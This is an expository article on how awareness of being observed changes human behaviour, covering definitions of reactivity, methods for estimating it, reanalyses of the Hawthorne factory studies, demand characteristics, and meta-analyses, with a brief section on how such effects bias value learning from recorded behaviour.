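# How being observed or recorded changes human conduct

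## What observer reactivity is and how it is measured

Observer reactivity is the change in a person's behavior that comes from awareness of being observed, recorded or studied. For example, someone who finishes a coffee in a shared office kitchen may wash the cup when a colleague is there but leave it in the sink when the room is empty. Reactivity troubles researchers because much of what they know about human conduct comes from people who knew they were being studied. Employers and police forces often count on it when they use cameras. Many writers call it the "Hawthorne effect", after factory experiments of 1924 to 1933. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne showed in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (2014) that writers have stretched the term to cover answering questionnaires, direct observation and simply knowing about a study.

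Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as reactivity. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman, 2024) sets out two standard definitions. The first counts any change that results from people's awareness of being studied, and the second counts any change that the researcher did not intend. The two mostly cover the same cases. Only the first covers volunteers who try hard, as planned, because an experimenter feigned enthusiasm, and only the second covers a conversation that an undercover researcher alters by her mere appearance. In *Reactivity and good data in qualitative data collection*, Zahle (2023) prefers a version of the second definition, because undercover fieldworkers also have to account for their influence on people who don't know they are being studied. The awareness definition works better for cameras and logs, because a hidden microphone can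 leave conversation unchanged until someone finds or suspects it, while a dummy camera with no lens may change behavior a good deal.

Being watched can mean three things: a person is present, a device is recording, or an audience may later see the record. In an office kitchen, a colleague at the counter can speak or react when someone leaves a dirty cup. A camera over the sink can't respond, but it makes a record that can be viewed later. The later audience might be an office manager who puts stills of dirty cups in the Friday email. Any of these can occur without the others. A visiting plumber may see the cup but record nothing and tell no one, a security system may overwrite its footage every night before anyone looks at it, and the manager may find the cup without a witness or a camera. If a study puts an observer with a video camera in the room and has a supervisor watch the tape, it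 introduces all three at once, and nobody can tell which of them changed people's behavior.

Reactivity depends on what the person believes at the moment of acting. Awareness of recording, meaning whether and how strongly someone has the record in mind at that moment, comes in degrees. An employee who signed a camera notice three years ago knows about the camera but may not have thought of it since. People can also be wrong about who their audience is. Zahle imagines a fieldworker whose hosts mistake her for a government spy. They hide from her how they get by, and she learns it only after convincing them that she is not a spy.

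### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Let Y stand for the behavior of interest, for example 1 if the person washes the cup and 0 if not. At any given moment each person has two possible values of Y, one for the case in which they are aware of an observer and one for the case in which they are not. Reactivity is the gap between them:

R = Y(aware) − Y(unaware)

R is 1 for someone who washes up only when the colleague is present, and 0 for someone who always washes up. Good conduct in front of a camera is therefore not evidence of reactivity by itself. R can also be −1, if someone would wash the cup when alone but forgets it because the colleague's presence flusters them.

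Reactivity is always specific to a particular behavior. Jiménez-Buedo (2021), in *Reactivity in social scientific experiments*, gives the example of a player in a money-sharing game who feels watched and sits up straight. This change in posture is reactivity, but it doesn't distort a measurement of how much money the player gives away. The same unease could also make the player more generous, which would distort the measurement.

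For any person at a given moment, only one of Y(aware) and Y(unaware) occurs. Somebody who washed a cup at ten past three in front of a colleague cannot also have been alone then. Every causal question has this problem, and medical trials get round it by comparing groups. Studies of reactivity have the further problem that Y(unaware) usually goes unrecorded, because recording it takes a recorder, and people who have the recorder in mind produce Y(aware) instead. Collecting more footage of people who know they are being filmed does not help, because it also shows only Y(aware).

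Epidemiologists meet the same gap in clinical trials, where patients get extra attention and know that somebody is following their progress. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, write s = 1 for life inside the trial and s = 0 for ordinary care, so that a patient on treatment a has two possible outcomes, Y(s=1, a) and Y(s=0, a). Without treatment and outcome data from outside the trial, nobody can recover the effect of the treatment in ordinary care unless they add an assumption. One that Ung and colleagues propose is that taking part shifts the outcome by the same amount whichever treatment the patient gets. The shift then drops out of the comparison between treatment a and its alternative b, on average:

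Y(s=1, a) − Y(s=1, b) = Y(s=0, a) − Y(s=0, b)

If observation changes behavior equally in both groups, researchers can still measure the difference between treatments, but not how people behave when unobserved. Suppose that a sign over the sink raises cup-washing from 70 to 80 percent in kitchens with a camera. Under this assumption, the sign also adds ten percentage points in kitchens without one, but the starting rate there could be 60 percent or 20 percent. The assumption can fail, and Jiménez-Buedo argues that the real danger to experiments is a reaction that differs between the treatment and control groups, because subtracting one group's result from the other's no longer removes it.

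### Four ways to reach the missing outcome

The cleanest method is to assign observers or cameras at random. If there are enough kitchens, those with and without cameras would have behaved alike had none been installed, so the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the average R, though not any one person's R. Researchers still have to measure cup-washing in the kitchens without cameras in a way that people there do not notice, such as counting dirty cups at midnight. Another weakness is contamination, the exposure of the comparison group to the treatment. People walk between kitchens and talk about the cameras, so the group without cameras can start washing up too. A difference near zero may then mean either that cameras have no effect or that they affect everybody.

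Researchers can also run an open observer alongside an unobtrusive measure, one that the person does not notice, such as a hidden sensor or a physical trace like the level of soap in a bottle. The two methods seldom measure exactly the same thing, and people tend to discover hidden observation over time. In the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation* of 2022, three American societies concerned with infections advise against using open observation to estimate how often hospital staff clean their hands in routine care, and they warn that staff come to notice covert observers as well. A person who has consented to a hidden sensor also knows that there is one.

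When an observer stays for a long time, researchers can compare people's early behavior with their later behavior. If people get used to a camera (habituation), their behavior should move from Y(aware) toward Y(unaware), and the change gives some idea of how strongly they reacted at the start. But behavior can also change because people tire, learn the task or meet different situations. If behavior stays the same, people may never have reacted, or they may be reacting as much on day ten as on day one. With a covert observer, awareness instead starts near zero and grows as staff begin to wonder who the observer is. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* reports a hospital trial in which observers used a cover story and limited each session to 15 minutes, because earlier work had suggested that hand cleaning increases after about that long.

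The remaining option is to study changes in observation that researchers did not arrange, as when a camera breaks, an inspector falls ill, or a new law puts recorders into one county in January and into its neighbor in July. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell urged governments to treat new social programs as experiments, and a change of observers can be treated the same way. The weakness of this method is that the reason for the change can distort the comparison. If a manager puts up a camera after the worst month for dirty cups, the next month would probably have been better anyway. The manager may also send a stern email the same week, which could itself change behavior. The comparison also needs a record kept the same way through both periods, which is often lacking because the record began with the camera.

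### A count and a sensor that disagree

Hospitals do compare human counts of hand cleaning with electronic ones. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes one such comparison in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The ward and numbers in the following example are invented. On the five weekdays of the first week, an observer with a clipboard stands in the corridor from ten to eleven and counts how often nurses clean their hands when they enter a room. A sensor in the wall dispenser, which the nurses don't know about, counts around the clock during that week and the next, when the observer is absent.

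| Who or what counted | When | Entries with clean hands |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Weekdays 10–11, week one | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Sensor | Weekdays 10–11, week one | 124 of 200 (62%) |
| Sensor | Weekdays 10–11, week two, no observer | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Sensor | All hours without the observer | 1,600 of 4,000 (40%) |

Anyone who sets the observer's 70 percent against the sensor's overall 40 will report a reactivity of 30 points. Eight of those points come from the instruments: in the very same hours the observer saw 16 cleanings that the sensor missed, because some nurses used bottles from their own pockets. Ten more come from the time of day. Mid-morning on a weekday, with a full staff, is better than the average hour even when nobody is standing in the corridor. That leaves 12 points, the step from 50 to 62, as the estimate of reactivity. Even the 12 depends on something that the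 ward cannot check, since the only hours in which anyone counted pocket bottles are the hours with an observer. If nurses reach for those bottles less often when they are alone, the true figure is higher than 12, and if they do so more often it is lower. (It also supposes that the second week was otherwise like the first.)

The ten points from the time of day are selection. Reactivity means that the same person, at the same moment, acts differently because of awareness. Selection means that the record takes in different people or different moments from the ones it should stand for. Writing E for an average, the total error of a record splits into the two:

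E[Y(aware), recorded] − E[Y(unaware), everyone] = E[Y(aware) − Y(unaware), recorded] + (E[Y(unaware), recorded] − E[Y(unaware), everyone])

With the sensor's figures for the ward, this is 62 − 40 = 12 + 10, where "everyone" means all hours as well as all nurses. Campbell and Stanley (1966), a widely used text on experimental design, lists selection and "reactive arrangements" as separate threats to generalizing a result to other settings. The two also need different remedies, since covering nights, weekends and more wards reduces selection but not reactivity. They can also interact, because the people who would change most in front of a camera may be the ones who refuse to have it in the room.

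### Systems that learn from recorded behavior

A value learner is a machine-learning system that infers what people want from what they do. One family of methods for this, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from recorded behavior and looks for a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and looks for behavior that earns it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a system that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

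A system that infers a person's reward from recorded trips can tolerate some oddity in its data, but the reward that explains those trips must also explain the trips nobody logs. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to carry behavior over to new situations, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) explains that the inference requires a correct account of how a person's reward leads to their actions. If that account leaves out the camera, whatever people did because of the camera can end up in the inferred reward. Habituation causes a different mismatch. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) points out that standard methods tend to assume a person's way of acting stays the same over time. Someone who is slowly forgetting about a recorder violates that assumption.

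Classic inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if no robot existed. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) object in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this leaves out deliberate teaching. A person who knows that a robot is learning to make coffee does better to show it where the spare beans are than to make one cup efficiently. Awareness can therefore make a demonstration more informative but less representative of how the person usually makes coffee.

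Chatbot developers use a related idea when they tune their models on people's choices between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the practice to revealed preference theory, the economists' view that behavior shows what an agent values, and criticizes AI researchers for largely adopting it without considering alternatives. The people making those choices generally know they are producing data.

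Jiménez-Buedo deliberately groups the causes of reactivity under one term, which is enough for judging whether an experiment is sound. A value learner must distinguish them because they affect the record in different ways. People may guess what an observer wants and supply it, based on cues psychologists call demand characteristics. Concern for reputation adds an audience term to their motive, a part that exists only because others may learn of the act. Fear of sanctions slows a driver near a speed camera but may not slow the same driver a mile later. People may also avoid being observed, as when the coffee drinker goes to a kitchen on another floor, so the record lacks the behavior altogether. Finally, observation can impair performance. A typist may make more mistakes while a supervisor watches, and a learner that treated those mistakes as choices would wrongly infer that the typist prefers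 to make them.

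## The Hawthorne experiments and their reanalyses

The Hawthorne Works was a Western Electric factory in Cicero, Illinois, outside Chicago, where about 30,000 people made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1933 engineers, managers and, later, Harvard academics ran six studies of its workers. The Hawthorne effect got its name and most of its reputation from two of these studies. One was a series of lighting tests, and the other was a five-year study of a handful of women who assembled relays, the switches in a telephone exchange.

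The National Research Council, an American scientific body, started the lighting tests to find out whether people produce more in brighter workplaces. General Electric, which sold lamps, contributed $50,000, according to Ergoweb's *Revisiting The Infamous Hawthorne Effect*. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, reconstruct the schedule. From November 1924 to April 1925 the experimenters varied the artificial light in three departments, where women mainly assembled relays and wound coils. In February 1926 they began again in one of the three. The lighting started at 4 foot-candles (a foot-candle is about the light that one candle throws on a surface a foot away) and reached 36 at its brightest. For the last phase the experimenters blacked out the windows with tape and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, which they kept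 for one day. They rearranged the lamps on Sundays, the only day the plant closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. They told the workers about each change.

Charles Snow, the MIT researcher who ran the tests, concluded that lighting made no difference to output. He published only a short article, and later writers relied on *Management and the Worker* (1939), the official account by Fritz Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric. Some of its stories are doubtful. In early 1927 Homer Hibarger, a company employee who worked with Snow, dimmed the light for two women to 0.06 foot-candles, roughly moonlight. *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) relates Roethlisberger and Dickson's claim that the two kept up their output. The log reprinted in *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019) shows output falling sharply at that level and the women objecting.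 Roethlisberger and Dickson also described an electrician who swapped bulbs for identical ones, after which the women said which light they preferred. According to Geoffroy, Hibarger admitted in 1956 that the experimenters had not deceived anybody in this way.

### The relay assembly test room

In April 1927 Hibarger began a separate experiment. He picked two women who got on well with others and asked them to choose four more, so that five could assemble relays while the sixth handed out parts. A relay had 35 parts and took less than a minute to put together. Each woman dropped her finished relays down a chute, where a device recorded each one. The study ran for 270 weeks, until June 1932, and the researchers divided it into 24 periods with different working conditions. Before each change the women went to a supervisor's office, where he told them about it and asked them to keep working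 as usual.

Geoffroy gives rounded figures for weekly output per woman in the periods that Roethlisberger and Dickson reported:

| Period | Began | Main change | Relays per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 1927 | None, women still in their department | 2,400 |
| 2 | May 1927 | Move to the test room | 2,400 |
| 3 | June 1927 | Pay depends on the output of the group | 2,500 |
| 7 | November 1927 | Two breaks a day, with snacks | 2,500 |
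| 8 | January 1928 | Work ends half an hour earlier, two women replaced | Sharp rise |
| 9 | March 1928 | Work ends an hour earlier | 2,900 |
| 10 | April 1928 | Full day again, breaks kept | 2,800 |
| 12 | September 1928 | No breaks, snacks or shorter hours | 2,900 |
| 13 | November 1928 | Breaks restored, no snacks | 3,000 |

Much else changed when the women entered the test room. Jones lists a smaller room with more even lighting, fans in summer, fewer types of relay to assemble, a new way of handling repairs, regular medical examinations and more freedom to talk. An observer sat with them and took over part of the supervisor's job.

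The psychologist John French named the Hawthorne effect in a 1953 handbook of research methods, though Ergoweb mentions that he used the phrase in 1950, and Geoffroy credits Roethlisberger with it. French wrote that the workers' output had risen markedly and that the increases were "related only to the special social position and social treatment they received". He cited only Roethlisberger and Dickson, whose statistics, Jones notes, went no further than simple correlations. French's version concerns status and attention from management, which is more than an observer's presence. Textbook writers simplified it. Jones quotes a 1982 textbook's claim that output went up with every change and kept rising even after the researchers brought back poor lighting and took away the rest breaks and the pay incentive.

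That passage treats the two experiments as one, and the women in the test room never lost their group pay. The surprising result comes from period 12, when the company withdrew the breaks and the shorter hours and weekly output still rose. But the women were working longer weeks. According to Geoffroy, Kompier pointed out in 2006 that the hourly output of four of the five fell. T. N. Whitehead, who published the detailed records in 1938, had already put the group's output in that period about 4 percent below its trend.

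Elton Mayo, the Harvard professor who made the studies famous, warned in his preface to *Management and the Worker* that earlier reports had created "an illusion of familiarity" with the experiment (quoted in Brannigan and Zwerman, 2001, *The Real Hawthorne Effect*).

### Pay, discipline and a clicking counter

Muldoon (2017) found in *The Hawthorne studies* that critics, most of them sociologists, had been challenging the studies since 1936. In 1967 Alex Carey, an Australian psychologist, examined the evidence on output. A reader's comment on Klein's (2009) blog post *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* reproduces a later statement of his conclusions. Carey held that the women in the test room did not represent any larger group, that the researchers made no use of output records from women outside it, and that five people are too few for reliable statistics. He thought the results fitted an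 old-fashioned view of work, in which money, discipline and a hard-driving boss raise output, but that the data were too poor to support that view either.

Carey also pointed to a second experiment. In August 1928 the researchers chose five other relay assemblers and left them in their usual department under ordinary conditions. They then changed only the pay, basing it on the output of these five instead of the whole department. Production rose 12.6 percent, from 1,634 to 1,840 components an hour, and fell to 1,531 when the old pay returned, according to *The Hawthorne Experiments* (Franke and Kaul, 1978). Only the rise was statistically significant. Carey observed that output had risen as much in five weeks under the new pay as it had in nine months in the test room. Geoffroy cites a survey of 21 leading organizational psychology textbooks that found the lighting tests in all of them and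 this experiment in none.

The psychologist H. M. Parsons added feedback to the explanation in *Science* in 1974. The device that registered each relay clicked, so a woman could hear how fast she was working, and under the new scheme her pay depended on how much the group finished. On Parsons's account, output rose because the women could track their performance and had a reason to improve it. The recorder would then have changed behavior even if nobody minded who saw the record. In interviews decades later, two of the women and one of the observers attributed the increase to money, because the women could double their pay. Such memories are weak evidence about a cause, but they come from the people whose awareness is in question.

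Franke and Kaul were the first to analyze the test-room data with regression, which estimates how much of a change goes with each of several factors. They averaged output over each of the first 23 periods and used the procedure to select from twelve possible factors. "Managerial discipline" accounted for 79 percent of the variation in hourly output, the Depression for 14 percent and scheduled rest for 4 percent, a total of 97 percent. Hourly output had risen from about 50 relays per woman to nearly 72. They attributed an estimated eight or nine of the additional relays to discipline, about six to the Depression and up to five to rest breaks, which left little of the increase to be explained by better human relations.

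The evidence for the factor credited with 79 percent is weaker than it looks. Franke and Kaul used "managerial discipline" to mean the replacement of two of the five women in January 1928, and they coded it as 0 through period 7 and 1 from period 8 on. This variable could also pick up the effects of anything else that began around then, such as the shorter working day, or that built up over the years, such as skill. With 23 data points and twelve candidate factors, the regression has little power to separate these effects. Pitcher argued in 1981 that the women were simply learning the job. Jones reports that two other critics, Wardwell and Schlaifer, disputed that the replacement amounted to discipline. In his log for the day, Hibarger stressed bad feeling between the two women and some of the others, while the historian Richard Gillespie put more weight on the pair's decision to hold back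 their output.

The replacements were also faster. One of them supported her family and pressed the others every day to produce more. Franke and Kaul estimated the gain separately for each place at the bench. They found gains of 11 and 14 relays an hour at the two places where the worker was replaced, about six for two of the women who stayed, and less for the third. A good part of the group's improvement was therefore selection, as described in the previous section, because the later averages include the two replacements.

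### A search for jumps in output

Jones returned to the test room in 1992 with weekly data for each woman. If the textbooks were right that every change raised output, he reasoned, then weeks with a change should stand out once he allowed for what the change did directly. In simplified form, his equation for a woman's hourly output in a given week is:

output = effect of working conditions + h × C + error

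C is 1 in a week when the researchers changed something and 0 otherwise, so h is the extra output that comes with change itself. The working conditions include rest time, days worked, illness, faulty materials and heat waves. Jones tried a narrow definition of change, which covers the starts of the 24 periods, and a broad one, which covers any altered condition and includes 88 of the 270 weeks.

In the raw averages under Jones's narrow definition, each of the five regular operators produced slightly less in the week of a change than in the week before. In the basic regression, estimates of h ranged from −0.74 to +0.93 relays an hour, for women who averaged between 60 and 73, and none differed reliably from zero. Under the broad definition, the only two estimates that came near statistical significance were negative. Jones again found essentially no Hawthorne effect when he allowed for delayed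 responses and the women's influence on one another, and when he looked for a rise in output in the weeks after each change.

This refutes the claim that output jumped with every change, but it leaves open whether the test room raised output all along. A constant gain from being watched would appear equally in weeks with and without a change, so h would be zero however large the gain was. Jones concedes that if the whole 270 weeks count as one experimental change, with no comparison group, there is in effect a single data point. He replies that French and the textbook writers never defined the effect that way. That is a fair answer to the textbooks, but the steady gain is more interesting for observer reactivity.

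### The recovered lighting data

Unlike the relay study, the lighting tests had no modern analysis for more than eighty years, and most writers believed the records no longer existed. Levitt and List, two economists at the University of Chicago, found the data for one department in a Milwaukee library and for the other two in a Boston archive, and read daily output off the original graphs. The estimates below come from their 2009 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 published version, they keep its main conclusion, that the famous patterns are "entirely fictional", but still allow for subtler effects.

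The first winter looks like a Hawthorne effect. Output in all three rooms rose to about 10 percent above its starting level, then slipped back when the tests stopped in April. Levitt and List estimate that output per worker in the whole plant grew by 1.4 percent a year. In the second round, the experimenters changed the light only in room 1, where output peaked at about 20 percent above its starting level. But output also rose substantially in room 2 and somewhat less in room 3, though the experimenters had stopped changing the light in both. When the tests paused for the summer, output fell in all three rooms, as it had the summer before, which suggests a seasonal cause. Output in room 1 later reached its highest level during a period with no experiment.

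The experimenters changed the light only on Mondays, so comparing output after a change with output on the previous working day meant comparing a Monday with a Saturday. Saturday output was very low, so output rose sharply after every lighting change, but it rose by the same amount on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. Monday output was still below that of the other weekdays in the working paper, although The Wilson Quarterly (2011) reported that Mondays were the most productive days. Charles Wrege, a historian of management at Cornell, offered an explanation in a comment under Klein's post. He said that on Saturdays the women assembled small orders of rarely requested relays, and that on Mondays they started late because the instructors had to prepare the paperwork for piece rates.

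To separate the lighting changes from such patterns, Levitt and List estimated the following equation, where r is the room and t the day:

Output(r,t) = δ₁E(r,t) + δ₂E(r,t−1) + β₁t + β₂t² + λ(r) + ΦX(r,t) + error

E is 1 on a day when the experimenters changed the artificial light, so δ₁ is the response on that day and δ₂ is the response on the next. The terms in t allow for a curved trend over time, and λ is each room's usual level. X covers other influences, including weather, day of the week, month, holidays, defective parts and how often someone checked output. The estimate was slightly negative for the day of the change and slightly positive for the day after. Their sum was just below zero, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

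Levitt and List also found that output in a room was 3 to 4 percent higher while experiments were under way than before they began, after adjusting for trends and the amount of light. This estimate rests mostly on room 1, which stayed in the experiment after the other two rooms had left. If output in room 1 was rising for an unrelated reason, the estimate would include that rise. Levitt and List therefore added a separate control for each room in each month, so that they compared only days in the same room and month. The difference disappeared, which means that output did not jump when experiments started or drop when they stopped. But these controls would also remove an effect that built up over several months, and Levitt and List leave open whether the original figure reflects such an effect or a coincidence.

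Their last test, which was new, compared responses to artificial light and daylight. Workers knew that the experimenters controlled the lamps but not the daylight, so if they were responding to the experiment, they should have reacted more to a change in artificial light than to an equal change in daylight. The estimates lean that way. More artificial light was associated with more output, significantly so in one of two versions of the equation, whereas daylight had a slightly negative and insignificant association. The effect is small, since a typical variation in artificial light changed output by less than 1 percent. It is also hard to read as a response to attention. Women who worked harder because the experimenters were taking an interest should have done so whether the lamps were turned up or down, but the positive estimate means that output tended to fall when the light did. The difference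 between the two kinds of light may exist simply because lamps over a bench help more than a bright sky outside.

Wrege disputed that Levitt and List had rediscovered the data. He wrote that the company destroyed its own copies on December 19, 1928, but that Snow had kept a set, which Wrege found in 1957 and which is now at Cornell. He thought Levitt and List had come across microfilm that Franke arranged in 1977. Franke and Kaul do mention microfilm copies of the Hawthorne documents in Milwaukee and at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, which supports him on this point. Wrege also said that Levitt and List used only the coil-winding department, but they analyze all three departments, so he was wrong or had not seen the full paper. In the published version, Levitt and List thank him for his comments.

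Wrege reported that, according to Snow's notes, relay output was already rising in October and November 1924, before the first lighting test, because the company had improved its manufacturing methods. A recession had also cut orders, so the women assembled fewer types of relay and could work faster. These changes offer another explanation for the promising results of the first winter. Wrege also questioned the later relay study, in which the researchers converted different relay types into standard units by a method they never published. Before conversion, he claimed, the women in the test room made 54 to 60 relays an hour, no more than the department had made during the lighting tests. If he was right, some of the celebrated rise in output came from the conversion, but he made the claim in a blog comment, and other researchers would have to check it.

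*Shining New Light on the Hawthorne Illumination Experiments* (Izawa, French and Hedge, 2011) is based on the Cornell papers. (This French is Michael, not John.) Izawa, French and Hedge complain that Levitt and List "glossed over" critical details of the experiments but, according to Ergoweb's reviewer, never specify which. Their paper does include details that Levitt and List's equation leaves out. Inspectors earned an hourly wage, coil winders a piece rate and relay assemblers a share of the group's earnings, so extra effort affected pay differently in each room. Inspectors needed light to spot defects, while an assembler could do much of her work by touch. Some lighting levels lasted 24 days and others only one.

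Izawa and colleagues then analyzed the three rounds of tests separately. In one part of the first round, output was higher when there was more light, but a similar treatment at another time of year did not produce the same result. They found no relationship in the second round. In the third, with the windows blacked out, the test group produced more when its light was lower relative to the control group's. This result matches the Hawthorne legend, but supervision also increased abruptly during that round.

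### Being watched, being managed and being paid

Snow thought that closer supervision and the psychology of the test had outweighed any effect of the lamps. These influences were hard to avoid because he needed output figures five times a day. To get them, Wrege wrote, the company split sixteen relay assemblers into two groups of eight, each with an instructor. The women were then supervised more closely, and a researcher took light readings at their benches. An instructor can raise output because the women know he is watching, which is reactivity. He can also raise it by fetching parts and solving problems, which would work just as well if they forgot he was there.

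The strongest hint that somebody's presence affected output comes from March 1927, when Hibarger moved his office into the lighting workshop. Output reached 119.5 percent of its starting level in the test group and 117 percent in the control group. But it had already begun to rise when the two groups swapped rooms earlier that month. Hibarger also worked for the company, and his opinion could affect a woman's job.

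Other episodes at the plant, however, suggest that observation had little effect on output. When the relay assemblers moved to the test room in May 1927, they gained an observer a month before their pay changed, and weekly output stayed at about 2,400. Getting used to a new room may have hidden a small gain. The new pay scheme then raised their output roughly 4 percent, to about 2,500, whereas women who got a similar scheme without leaving their department improved by 12.6 percent. If observation had added much to the effect of money, the test room should have had the larger gain. In 1931 the researchers moved fourteen men who wired telephone equipment into a room with an observer, who watched them for more than six months under orders not to interfere. Their pay scheme and output stayed the same. The men could have produced 15 to 20 percent more without much effort, but they held one another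 back for fear that management would raise the quota.

These comparisons are imperfect because the groups differed in sex, job and year, and the wiring men worked through the Depression. Still, they make it unlikely that an observer's presence reliably produced gains as large as those in the relay room. Geoffroy attributes the whole increase there to discipline and pay, but the data cannot establish this any more than they can establish an effect of friendly attention. *The Economist* also overstated the case when it covered Levitt and List's paper under the line "Being watched may not affect behavior, after all". A Harvard blog post with the same title as the paper, *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, rightly called that line misleading. To measure the effect of observation in the test room, the company would have needed a second group of women with the same pay,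 breaks and supervision, whose relays were counted without their knowledge.

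## What people do when they know they are being studied

A volunteer who learns that she is in a study usually wonders what it is about. She picks up clues from the consent form, the questions and the researcher's manner, and guesses what the researcher hopes to find or would approve of. Then she shifts her behavior toward it, perhaps without noticing. The American psychiatrist Martin Orne named these clues demand characteristics in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). He also noticed how much people will do once they have agreed to take part in research. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favor, they asked why, but people who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. He also gave volunteers 2,000 sheets of additions to work through, expecting them to quit out of boredom, but they were still working when the experimenter gave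 up after five and a half hours.

Orne and his colleague Karl Scheibe tested the effect of the clues themselves in 1964. Other researchers had reported that people who spend hours cut off from sights and sounds become confused and hallucinate. Orne and Scheibe put volunteers, one at a time, in the same ordinary lit room for four hours. For half of them, they made the experiment look risky beforehand with a medical history, a tray of emergency drugs and a panic button. They told the other half that they were a comparison group. The volunteers who had seen the panic button did worse than the comparison group on most of the tests.

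People who know they are being studied may want to help the researcher or to look good to her, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a volunteer is paid according to the dice rolls he reports, and he guesses that the researcher expects people to cheat. Cheating would help her, but reporting honestly would make a better impression. In one study that McCambridge and colleagues review, ten pediatricians let researchers tape their consultations for what they took to be a study of communication. They prescribed antibiotics in 17 percent of viral cases, for which antibiotics are useless, compared with 46 percent when nobody was taping. The doctors did not know that the researchers were interested in prescribing, so they were probably not trying to produce a particular result, but they may have wanted to look careful. Some of the gap could also come from a difference in measurement, because researchers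 judged the taped cases directly and relied on medical records for the others.

### When the question itself changes behavior

Being asked about a behavior can also change it, even in someone who has no wish to please anybody. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect. A student who has to write down how much he drank last week may be adding it up for the first time, and may drink less because he dislikes the total. If so, he might have cut down just as much if he had found the questionnaire in a magazine.

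People who want to please the researcher should move in whatever direction they think the researcher favors, and stop if they believe that nobody will check, whereas people whose attention has been caught should move toward their own goals whether or not anybody checks. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because most of the studies concern health, where the researcher hopes that people will drink less and many of the drinkers hope so too.

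The trials reviewed by McCambridge and colleagues show how hard it is to tell why being studied changes behavior. Granberg and Holmberg compared 4,720 Swedes interviewed before an election with 4,999 interviewed afterwards. Official records showed that 95 percent of the first group had voted and 93 percent of the second. The interview may have made people think about voting, or feel that they had practically promised the interviewer they would vote. In another trial, 11 of 123 men who filled in an online questionnaire about prostate testing went on to have the test, compared with 2 of 126 who got no questionnaire. The questions may have told some of these men something new, which would support the explanation that questions draw attention to a subject, but the numbers are tiny. McCambridge and Day came closer to isolating the effect of the questions by giving a questionnaire on alcohol to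 only some of the students in their study. Two to three months later, the students who had answered it reported slightly less drinking and fewer related problems on four of nine measures. But they could also work out from the questionnaire that the study was about drinking, and the results again relied on self-reports.

In *Shedding light on research participation effects in behaviour change trials*, MacNeill, Foley and colleagues (2016) took 20 people who smoked, drank too much, ate badly or rarely exercised through the opening stages of a trial, from screening to random assignment, and interviewed them about the experience three months later. Most had left the first session meaning to change something, but in most cases the intention was gone within a day. Only one, a smoker, reported a significant change. A man who took little exercise said he now resolved more often to start tomorrow,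 but "Tomorrow doesn't come, but that's about it." The participants knew that this was a mock trial and that nobody expected them to act on it, so they had less reason than usual to please the researchers. The interviews suggest that questions alone are much more likely to make people think about changing than to make them act, though without a comparison group the study can't rule out small effects.

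### Two attempts at an average

McCambridge and colleagues looked for studies that had set out to measure a Hawthorne effect on behavior and found 19, all but one in health research. They left out the factory data because the management had changed along with the observation. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues later pooled 15 newer studies of healthy people and of patients and professionals outside hospital wards (*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, 2022).

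Both reviews express their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose half of the people who are not in any study go for a screening test, so their odds are 1. If taking part in a study has an odds ratio of 1.17, it raises the odds to 1.17, which means that about 54 in 100 go instead of 50. The last column of the table converts each estimate in the same way. The intervals give the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

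| Review | Studies pooled | Odds ratio (95% interval) | 50 in 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCambridge and colleagues | All 14 with yes-or-no outcomes | 1.17 (1.06 to 1.30) | 54 |
| | 8 on being observed or studied | 1.21 (1.03 to 1.41) | 55 |
| | 6 on answering questions | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.15) | 52 |
| | 5 randomized trials | 1.06 (0.98 to 1.14) | 51 |
| Berkhout and colleagues | All 15 | 1.41 (1.13 to 1.75) | 59 |
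| | 8 with better evidence | 1.04 (0.99 to 1.09) | 51 |
| | 7 with weaker evidence | 1.79 (1.27 to 2.50) | 64 |

The results behind these averages vary widely. Twelve of the 19 studies in the earlier review found a statistically significant effect of some kind, and five clearly found none. One of those five compared academic peer reviewers who knew they were in a study with reviewers who did not, and found their reviews equally good. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is "no single Hawthorne effect" and that researchers who use the term should say what they mean by it. They suggest "research participation effects" as a starting point, because it doesn't imply that everything from a questionnaire to an observer in the room affects people in the same way.

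The weaker studies in the later review show a much larger effect than the better ones, but there are good reasons to distrust the difference. Only four of the 15 compared people who knew about the observation with people who didn't. Two compared people who had agreed to take part in a study with people who had refused. Those who agreed may already have been more conscientious or better informed, so the gap between the groups mixes reactivity with selection. Berkhout and colleagues include selection in their definition of the Hawthorne effect, so their overall figure of 1.41 is a poor estimate of how much awareness changes behavior.

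Comparing the same people before and after they join a study can mislead because of regression to the mean. People tend to sign up for a neck pain trial when their pain is at its worst, so on average they will feel better a few weeks later even if joining did nothing for them. One of the pooled studies found such an improvement between the first screening and the start of treatment. Researchers can avoid both this problem and selection bias by telling a random half of the willing patients about the observation and comparing the two halves.

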